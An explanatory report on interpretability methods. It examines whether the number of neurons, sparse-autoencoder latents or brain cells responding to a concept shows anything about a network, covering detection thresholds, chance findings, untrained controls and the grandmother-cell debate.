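# Does the Number of Units Encoding a Concept Reveal Anything About a Model?

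## What is counted, and what people infer from the count

A unit count is the number of elements in a neural network, artificial or biological, that respond to a particular concept under a stated test. Researchers report such counts for languages, people, places and other concepts. Readers tend to infer other things from them, such as what the network does well, what it is biased towards or what its training data contained. Several quite different factors determine the count, and whether these inferences are justified depends on those factors.

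In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) searched LLaMA-2 70B, a language model that Meta trained mainly on English text, for neurons that fire much more readily for one or two languages than for the others. They found 836 for English and 6,082 for French. These counts fit two opposite readings equally well. If more neurons mean more ability, the model is better at French, which would be odd given its training. Tang and colleagues speculate instead that English needs fewer neurons because it is the model's dominant language.

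### Neurons, layers and directions

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which commonly turns negative sums into zero or close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Tang and colleagues treat a neuron as active when its activation exceeds zero. LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons of the kind they examined.

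For each input, the activations in a layer form a list of numbers, the activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a vector with 1,000 entries, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the entries. In a layer of two neurons, (1, 0) is the direction of the first neuron alone, while (0.6, 0.8) mixes both. The activation vector (3, 4) has a value of 5 along the mixed direction, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

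Directions matter here because what a network represents need not correspond to any single neuron. The literature often uses "concept" and "feature" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. A *concept* is a category or property that people name, such as French, San Francisco or the number five. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives concepts two roles. They divide things into those they apply to and those they don't, and having one enables certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, whether or not anybody has a word for it.

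The usual model of a feature is a direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector *h* as a weighted sum of *d* feature directions:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $f_i$ is its value on the current input. When the text is in French, the feature for French (if there is one) has a large value, and its direction makes up a large part of the sum. There can be more features than dimensions if the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition.

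### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to count the neurons for any one concept. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, describes one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It is unclear whether a count of neurons for Philadelphia should include it.

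A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this problem. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activation vectors as sums of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Each element of the dictionary is a *latent*, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each latent is on the activation vector *x*:

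$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction $W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ and tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the directions of the active latents, with *F* standing for the dictionary width:

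$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Training adjusts all the weights *W* and offsets *b* to make the following loss small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The researcher picks λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The widest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text.

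Templeton and colleagues call latents "features", as many papers do, but the two are different. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping latent activity low, and nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to what the model later does with its activations. A latent is therefore at best an estimate of a feature. The latents also leave out part of the activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, and the model may well use some of the remainder.

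Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE's list of features is complete and whether those features are indivisible, and found that neither holds. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one when inserted into it, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. When a second SAE learned to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first, many latents turned out to be combinations of others. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives the example of an "Einstein" latent that split into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Whether the dictionary has one element for Einstein or three shared ones therefore depends partly on how the elements are counted. More worryingly, the survey by Shi and colleagues reports that on several common evaluations, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully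 trained ones.

People count neurons in brains, neurons in artificial networks and latents in SAEs, and they draw similar conclusions from all of these counts. This report therefore uses *unit* to mean any single element that someone counts.

### Responding to a concept and doing something with it

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active along with instances of the concept. It must also have a functional role, so that removing or changing the part removes or changes the role of the concept in the network's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it could do before.

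Most unit counts test only the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention. *Ablation* means switching units off to see what the system can no longer do. When Tang and colleagues set the activations of French-specific neurons to zero, the model's French got worse. *Steering* means pushing activations up or down, or along a chosen direction, to see whether the output changes accordingly.

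Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. The fifth is that the model uses the feature causally, which takes ablation or steering to establish. The sixth is a full account of the mechanism that correctly predicts cases it was never fitted to. A bare count of responding units belongs near the bottom of this scale, but people often draw conclusions about causal use from it.

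### Why brains suggested the inference

People inferred importance from size long before language models existed. Neuroscience students learn to do this from Penfield's homunculus, a drawing of the human body with each part scaled to the amount of cortex that serves it. *A Star in the Brainstem Reveals the First Step of Cortical Magnification* notes that the hands and lips take up far more cortex than the back and legs, which are larger but matter less for touch. Similarly, in vision, a very large number of neurons serve the small central region of the visual field.

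Comparative anatomists turned the pattern into a rule, Jerison's principle of proper mass, which states that the amount of neural tissue behind a function reflects how much processing the function needs. *Integrating brain, behavior, and phylogeny to understand the evolution of sensory systems* applies it to shorebirds that probe for food with their beaks, in which the brainstem nucleus that receives touch signals from the beak is enlarged. The rule has exceptions even in brains, and *Digitized endocasts and brains* describes it as intuitive and often demonstrated but not foolproof. Applying it to artificial networks also takes an extra step, because a concept such as French is not a place on a sensory surface with receptors that one can count independently, as a fingertip is.

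### Four inferences

People draw at least four conclusions from a large count, often without saying which one they mean.

**Capability** is the claim that the network handles the concept well. It would be supported if, across many concepts, those with more units also had higher scores on new tasks, and if ablating the units lowered the scores. High ability with few or no units counts against it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the CLIP research, reports that the model could often recognise that a photo came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not seem to break down neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape. This single case leaves open a loose correlation between count and ability, but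 it shows that a count of zero does not imply inability.

**Bias** means that the network tends toward certain judgements when the input gives no reason for them. The direct test is to change only the concept, such as the nationality in an otherwise identical question, and see whether the judgement changes. If the judgement stays the same across many such swaps, the claim of bias fails, however many units respond to nationality.

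In one CLIP model, about 4% of the neurons for geographic regions are for Africa, which has roughly 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. This may reflect neglect, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* cautions that the model could still represent individual African countries through combinations of neurons. By the study's estimates, the layer has around a hundred regional neurons, so only about four are for Africa, and reclassifying one of them would noticeably change the percentage.

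The same study has stronger evidence of bias, which doesn't depend on a count. CLIP's internal vector for an image of the word "Terrorist" was closer to its vector for "Muslims" than to that of any other word the researchers tried, excluding words that contain "terror". The association reveals the bias, and a single unit can carry it. Conversely, a unit for a sensitive topic may do no harm. In a hypothetical example from the study, CLIP's neuron for hateful content helps match hateful images with captions that refute them. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

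**Salience** is how readily a concept shapes processing or output when other concepts are also available. Testing it requires presenting competing concepts together. The CLIP researchers showed the model a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" laid over it eight times, and the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. To support an inference from counts to salience, one would count the units for each concept beforehand and check, over many such tests, that the concept with more units usually has more influence. Tang and colleagues mention a tendency in LLaMA-2 that doesn't fit this pattern: it answers Chinese questions in English, although English has by far the fewest specific neurons of the seven languages they counted.

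**Training frequency** is the claim that the concept was common in the training data. This is the easiest of the four to check, at least when the data are public, because one can count occurrences. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did so for 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they measured how well a linear map approximated the model's own calculation and counted how often the two parts of each fact, such as the country and its capital, occurred together in the training text. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82. A regression on such measurements could then estimate how often a term had appeared in training, and it still had low error on a different model with different training data. A network's internals therefore do carry information about training frequencies,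 but this study measured the quality of a linear map and did not count units.

The number of units selective for a language can be a poor guide to what a model encodes about it. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) gave sentences in eight foreign languages to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian text, and identified selective units with the method of Tang and colleagues. Japanese had by far the most. English, French, German and Turkish had none, although modern Persian has many English and French loanwords. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese produces activation patterns that are easy to separate because its script is so unlike Persian script. They interpret the counts as mainly reflecting whether the signal for a language sits in dedicated units or shared ones, and a small count doesn't mean that the model lacks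 the information.

### Other ways to measure how much a network gives to a concept

A count is one measure of size among several, and the others can disagree with it.

*Variance explained* is the share of the variation in activations across a set of inputs that the concept accounts for. It depends on how often the concept appears in those inputs. If a concept adds a fixed amount *a* to one neuron's activation whenever it is present, and is present in a fraction *p* of the inputs, it contributes a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. This is $0.25a^2$ at *p* = 0.5 and about $0.01a^2$ at *p* = 0.01, so the rarer concept contributes about 25 times less variance even though the neuron responds to it just as strongly.

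*Summed activation energy* is the sum of the squared activations while the concept is present. A neuron that has the same high activation on every input contributes a lot of energy but no variance. *Effect on output* differs from both, since later layers can amplify a faint signal or make no use of a strong one. Measuring it requires an intervention.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a small network learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every held-out example, but in the layer just before the answers, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Most units responded to the easy property, which tended to explain more of the activity even in units that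 carried information about the hard one. Ranking the properties by unit count or variance would therefore have put the hard one far behind, even though the network was equally accurate on both.

*Dimensions occupied* is the number of independent directions that a concept takes up, and it can stay the same while the unit count changes. For example, a concept might move the activation vector of a 100-neuron layer by 1 along a single direction. In one network, that direction is a single neuron, which rises by 1. In another, it runs equally through all 100 neurons, and each rises by 0.1. The concept occupies one dimension in both networks. If all the neurons start from zero, the summed energy is also the same, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, and a later layer that reads along the direction receives the same signal. But if the count includes every neuron that rises by more than 0.05, the first network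 has 1 unit for the concept and the second has 100. With a threshold of 0.5, the first still has 1 and the second has none.

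## How the detection rule and the test sample set the number

In the example of the two 100-neuron networks, the second network had either 100 units for the concept or none, depending only on the threshold. To get a count, a researcher chooses the stimuli (the inputs to show the network), records every unit's activation on them, turns each unit's activations into a score for the concept, and counts the units whose scores pass the threshold. A different choice at any of these steps can change the count, even though the network stays the same.

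Whether a unit counts as a detector can depend on which score the rule uses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), which re-examines units that earlier work had labelled as object detectors, uses measures such as recall and the false-alarm rate. For dogs, recall is the share of dog images on which a unit fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images on which it fires. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show a dog, and that a unit fires on 90 of those and on 495 of the other 9,900. Its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it separates dogs from everything else fairly well, but only 90 of the 585 images that activate it, or about 15%, show a dog. A rule based on the gap between the two rates would count this unit, but a rule that requires most of its activity to come from dogs would not.

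### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the whole procedure for image-recognition networks. They used images from Broden, a collection labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. Their units were convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Each filter's output is therefore a map of activations that researchers can lay over the image and compare with the labels.

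For each unit *k*, the method finds the cut-off that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The pixels above the cut-off form a mask $M_k$. If $L_c$ is the region that carries the label for concept *c*, the score is the intersection of the two divided by their union, summed over images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

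A unit counts as a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. For example, a mask of 1,000 pixels and a labelled region of 2,000 pixels that share 200 pixels have a union of 2,800, which gives a score of 0.07. That unit passes, although 80% of its active area lies outside the labelled region. A unit that passes for several concepts gets only the label with the highest score. The headline figure, "unique detectors", is the number of concepts with at least one unit, so ten dog units count the same as one.

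Freiesleben objects that the 0.04 cutoff is surprisingly low and that the paper gives no reason for it. Even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of units pass. But people often accept the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels.

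Bau and colleagues report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that the ranking of concepts within one network is stable. People rely on that ranking when they ask whether a model has more units for one concept than for another.

The count also seems to depend on the activation cut-off, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied from the top 0.25% of positions to the top 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the journal version of the study. At looser settings, more units got labels for colours and textures. Two units that detected paintings and horses at the usual setting both became detectors of the colour brown, which raised the count for brown and lowered the count for horses in the same network.

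Arithmetic explains part of this. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If brown covered 20% of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them could score at most 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, even if every active pixel were brown, so it could never reach the threshold of 0.04. With a cut-off that made the unit active on 4% of pixels, the highest possible score would be 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues found that object classes with more detector units in one ResNet did not tend to have better detectors. The correlation between the number of units for a class and the average score of those units was only 0.08.

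A concept that is missing from Broden gets a count of zero even if the network represents it. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A unit that detects something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap too little with "chair" to be counted. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

Even for concepts that have labels, the count depends on the choice of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with the ADE20k images in the Broden dataset and once with its Pascal images. Sixty neurons got very different labels. With ADE20k, neuron 185 was a chair detector and neuron 239 a pool-table detector, but with Pascal both were horse detectors, so the number of horse neurons among these two was either zero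 or two. The 60 neurons do not appear to be polysemantic, since their score for the other dataset's concept was usually below 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those from ADE20k.

### How many units pass by chance

Many studies use a significance test instead of a fixed score. The test gives each unit a *p*-value, the probability of a response pattern at least as strong as the one observed if the unit had no connection to the concept. Suppose a network has 10,000 units and none of them responds to the concept. At *p* < 0.01, about 100 units will pass anyway. If the units were independent, that number would mostly fall between 80 and 120, but units in a network share inputs, so an unlucky set of stimuli can push many of them over the threshold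 together. Across 50 such concepts, the researcher can expect about 5,000 spurious unit-concept pairs.

The number of stimuli also affects how many genuine responders the test detects. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 units respond to the concept. With a few images, the test might detect 100 of them, which makes 198 units when added to the 98 spurious ones. With many images, it might detect all 200, raising the total to 298. A concept with more test examples can therefore appear to have more units.

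The usual way to reduce false positives is to use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives *p* < 0.000001 and an expected 0.01 false positives in the whole network, but it also excludes units that respond weakly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass.

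*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they did not correct for the number of tests. The paper repeats the demonstration with a version of the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at *p* < 0.05 without correction.

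Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, did correct their significance tests for the number of neuron-concept pairs. They searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, for neurons that respond to single diagnostic codes in hospital data. The best pair was significant in two of four prediction tasks. In one of the other two, the chosen neuron had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons, but some neuron has to rank first, and the corrected *p*-value was 1.00.

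### The dispute over number-selective units

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported that a network trained only to classify objects in photographs had developed units that encode number. They showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three styles. One style had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total dot area and density constant, and the third used different shapes within a constant overall outline. They tested 16 numbers, with seven images for each combination of number and style, for a total of 336 images.

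A unit was counted if its response differed significantly between numbers (*p* < 0.01) and neither style nor the interaction of style and number had a significant effect. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this rule. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it, much as number neurons in monkeys do. For 1,110 units that number was one, and for only 19 it was 22. It could not be five for any unit, because no image showed five dots.

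The total also depends on what counts as one unit. The layer has 768 filters, each applied at 49 positions, and Nasr and colleagues counted every position separately. A single filter could therefore contribute up to 49 number units, while Network Dissection would count it once.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With 20 images for each combination of number and style, only about 2% of the units passed, and with 80 none did. They also ran the original small test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed, a higher percentage than in the trained network. They concluded that the number units appeared only because the sample was too small.

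Ordinary false positives cannot explain these figures, though. If the test's assumptions hold, at most about 376 of the 37,632 units would pass by chance, roughly a tenth of the number Nasr and colleagues found. The chance rate for the first part of the rule would also stay near 1% with more images. The second part explains the decline better. A unit passes that part when the test finds no significant effect of style, which is easy with few images because small effects go undetected. With more images, even a slight sensitivity to dot size or total area becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. The drop to zero is therefore good evidence that the units were sensitive to the look of the dots, but much weaker evidence that they did not respond to number.

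In a further experiment that fits this reading, Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to report the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units passed the test. About 60% still passed with 100 images per combination. But the network's accuracy was 95.6% on images like those in its training and only 64.2% when the size of the dots varied 50% more, so having these units did not guarantee that it could report number in general.

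Members of the original group later ran a larger test in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021). They used 600 images with zero to four dots, or 40 per combination if divided evenly, and 10.47% of the units passed. This is hard to reconcile with a fall to 2% at 20 images, although this test also differed in using a narrower range of numbers and blank images for zero. When they used numbers from 0 to 30, they found that 9.3% passed. Like Zhang and Wu, they found a higher percentage in an untrained network, 16.91%, but the average responses of those units varied far more.

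The researchers disagree about what the untrained networks show. Zhang and Wu consider number units in a random network absurd, and so take them as proof that the method is flawed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units after shuffling AlexNet's weights and took them as a clue to how newborn animals can have a sense of number. Both readings are possible, because random filters can respond consistently to dots. Random networks also contain units selective for things other than number. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports such units for 39 of 1,000 object classes. On either reading, the 9.6% alone is not evidence of anything the network learned.

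The number units may still carry useful information as a group. Nasr and colleagues trained a small network on the responses of their 3,601 units to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was correct for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also attributes number information to groups of units, and it does report a difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet for photographs of real scenes.

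### Number neurons in language models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for number neurons in 17 language models from five families. Every model had neurons that closely tracked the size of a number, but the response pattern the researchers saw depended on how they selected the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. This ranking missed neurons with a bell-shaped response, because a neuron that responds most to 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, and less on either side, has a linear correlation close to zero. With a more flexible rule, which fitted a curve and tested it on held-out data, they found hundreds to thousands of these bell-shaped neurons in every model.

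Some of these neurons might only detect particular digits, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they responded in the same way to "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the bell-shaped neurons' responses to digits and words had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. The bell-shaped neurons seem to respond to magnitude to some degree, but a rule that accepted any clear correlation would also count many random neurons.

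### Rules that fix the total in advance

Some detection rules fix the total number of units in advance. A rule that keeps the top 1% of 10,000 units always returns 100, even if the network is untrained. When several concepts share that total, the count for each depends on which others are tested. Suppose French gets 40 units, German 35 and Spanish 25. If the researcher adds Japanese to the test and 60 Japanese units score in the top 100, only 40 places remain for the three European languages. French might fall to 16 although the network is unchanged. Tang and colleagues used a top-1% rule of this kind to find language-specific neurons.

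Network Dissection has two less obvious quotas. It gives each unit only one label, so a unit counted for one concept can't be counted for another. Its cut-off is also relative, so every unit is active at about 0.5% of positions, however weak its strongest responses are.

### Held-out stimuli, untrained controls and calibrated profiles

One safeguard is to select units on one set of stimuli and test them on another. Of 100 units that passed by chance at *p* < 0.01, only about one should pass again. Wu and colleagues applied this check to the most concept-selective neurons in a representative model. They measured selectivity as the difference between the average responses with and without the concept, divided by the responses' spread. Selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2, and for several concepts it dropped below the level that pseudo-concepts reached.

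New stimuli don't help if they share the flaw of the old ones. If dot area changes with number in both sets, a unit that responds to area will pass the test on both. An untrained control can expose some of these cases, because it shows how many units the architecture and the stimuli produce without learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes effects that vanish after correction for multiple tests from harder cases, where the effect is large compared with chance but not with a randomised network. The number units in Zhang and Wu's untrained network are a harder case. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained version.

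Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds several such checks into one procedure. The test case is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and the concepts are elements of the programming language Python. To find neurons for the `for` loop, Wilam generates prompts that contain such a loop, with variable names, nesting and length varying at the rates found in real code. A second set contains the word "for" in other roles, for example inside a comment. A third set, of ordinary code, supplies the baseline. Each activation *x* becomes

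$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and spread at the same kind of position in ordinary code. The profile is the average *z* over the loop prompts minus the average over the prompts with the bare word. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the word alone. This makes neurons comparable: a raw difference of 0.5 amounts to five spreads if $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, and to almost nothing if it is 10.

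Wilam then draws the prompts a second time and compares the two lists of the 5% of neurons with the highest values. At the first training checkpoint, the lists typically shared 84% of their neurons. In an untrained model they shared 28%, well above the 5% expected for random lists, so a repeatable result isn't enough to show learning. A profile also has to be larger than one computed after shuffling the prompts' labels. The real profiles were typically about ten times larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

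Even with these checks, the choice of baseline changed which neurons made the list. Wilam tried coarser baselines, which pooled kinds of position that the original kept apart. Depending on the baseline, the new lists typically shared 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones, and this overlap was lower than that between two draws of the prompts for 78 to 167 of the 169 Python elements. Changing the mix of prompts also had a large effect, typically more than twice that of redrawing them.

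The procedure gives a better-founded list of neurons, but it doesn't show which concept has more of them, because the list always contains the top 5%, or 7,373 of 147,456 neurons, whether the concept is a common loop or an obscure built-in function. Counting the neurons above a fixed value instead, such as 2, would again make the total depend on the baseline, because that value is in units of $\sigma_0$.

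## How many brain cells respond to one person: the grandmother-cell debate

Researchers can test every unit in an artificial network, but electrodes in a human brain pick up only a few dozen neurons at a time from a region that contains about a billion. Researchers must therefore estimate from a very small sample how many cells respond to a given person. They have argued since the 1960s about whether the brain represents each person with dedicated cells or with a pattern of activity across shared ones.

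### Grandmother cells and population codes

The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) retells the story. In it, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon treats Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, by removing the brain cells that encode his mother. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

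Around the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units", neurons that respond to complex things such as faces, hands and objects. Barwich warns against confusing gnostic units with grandmother cells. A cell that responds to faces in general would fit Konorski's proposal, but it would not be evidence of a cell for one particular grandmother.

In the rival theory, population coding, a person corresponds to a pattern of activity across many cells, and each cell takes part in the patterns for many people. If each of 100 cells stands for one person, the group can represent 100 people, but if each cell can be on or off and the whole pattern matters, Collins and Jin calculate in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Silent cells also carry information in such a code, so the number of active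 cells is a poor measure of how much of the network represents the person.

A sparse code lies between a grandmother-cell code and a fully distributed one. Each concept activates a small share of the cells, and each cell responds to a small share of the concepts.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and fine wires alongside them picked up signals from nearby neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is central to memory.

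In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers identified the pictures that made a neuron respond, and in a later session they showed three to eight different views of the same people or things. To count as a response, a neuron's activity had to exceed its average baseline by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire.

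In one patient, a neuron in the left hippocampus fired in response to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. In a different patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Another recording showed responses to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The responses seem to depend on what the patient thinks a picture shows, which is why researchers call these neurons concept cells.

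The wires picked up 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were mixtures of several neurons whose spikes the analysis could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual range as 1–3%. The 2.8% leaves out the 861 units that responded to no pictures, and the average over all 993 units is about 0.4%.

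### How a few dozen cells become a few million

The share of pictures that an average cell responds to equals the share of cells that an average picture activates. For example, if researchers record 1,000 cells while showing 100 pictures and count 400 responses, each cell responds to an average of 0.4 pictures (0.4% of them), and each picture activates an average of four cells (also 0.4%). So researchers can estimate how many cells respond to a person without finding most of those cells.

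The same reasoning shows why finding one Jennifer Aniston neuron implies that there are many others. If exactly one neuron in a billion responded to each person or thing, each pair of unit and picture would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being a match. A session with 47 units and 94 pictures tests 4,418 pairs, so the chance of finding any match in 21 such sessions would be about 1 in 11,000. To get an average of one response per session, each picture would have to activate about 1 in 4,418 neurons, or some 226,000 of the billion. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found about six responsive units per session. The calculation assumes that the electrodes sample neurons at random, but having one cell per person could fit these results only by an extraordinary coincidence.

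In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made a formal estimate from 1,425 units, recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. They define sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of stimuli that a neuron responds to. Their model treats each response as a yes or no, assumes that neurons respond independently and gives every neuron the same *a*. Before seeing the data, it treats all values of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability density for *a* is then

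$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

If a cell responds to none of 100 pictures, the average estimate of sparseness is 1/102, or about 1%, because a cell with a true value of 1% would often respond to none of them either. One cell therefore can't show that sparseness is far below 1%. Dozens of silent cells together make a much smaller value likely, so Waydo and colleagues combined the cells within each session and averaged the resulting curves over the 34 sessions.

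The averaged curve had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. The medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain contain about a billion neurons, so a typical picture activates about 5 million of them at the mean sparseness and a little over 2 million at the peak. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a sparseness of 0.54% also means that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them.

Later work often uses the lower figure. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of neurons per concept at about 0.23%, citing Waydo and colleagues. That figure is the peak of the same lopsided curve, so the two figures do not show that the estimate has fallen with better data. Rey and colleagues cite the same work for fewer than a million neurons per concept, which is below both of the original figures.

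As with artificial networks, the result depends on the threshold. When Waydo and colleagues counted responses three standard deviations above baseline instead of five, the mean rose from 0.54% to 1.2%. When they kept the threshold at five but left out half of the unresponsive neurons, in case some of these have nothing to do with recognising objects, the mean rose to 0.9%.

They still regard their estimates as upper bounds, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a recording. In one part of the hippocampus, up to 140 neurons may be within range of a bundle of four wires, but researchers typically identify only one to five per electrode. Collins and Jin suggest there may be 30 undetected silent cells for every cell reported. If none of those silent cells responded to the picture, the 0.54% estimate would fall to about 0.017%, or some 170,000 neurons.

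### Most cells respond to almost nothing

The assumption that all neurons share one sparseness is badly wrong. The results of Waydo and colleagues already hinted at this. At a sparseness of 0.54%, their model predicts that about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session will respond to at least one picture, but the actual average was about eight.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on published recordings of 1,194 hippocampal units from people who had each seen about 97 pictures. The units gave 304 responses in total, an average sparseness of 0.26%. If every unit had that sparseness, the numbers would be roughly those in the middle column below.

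| Pictures responded to | Expected with one sparseness | Observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 925 | 1,019 |
| One | 236 | 113 |
| Two or more | 33 | 62 |

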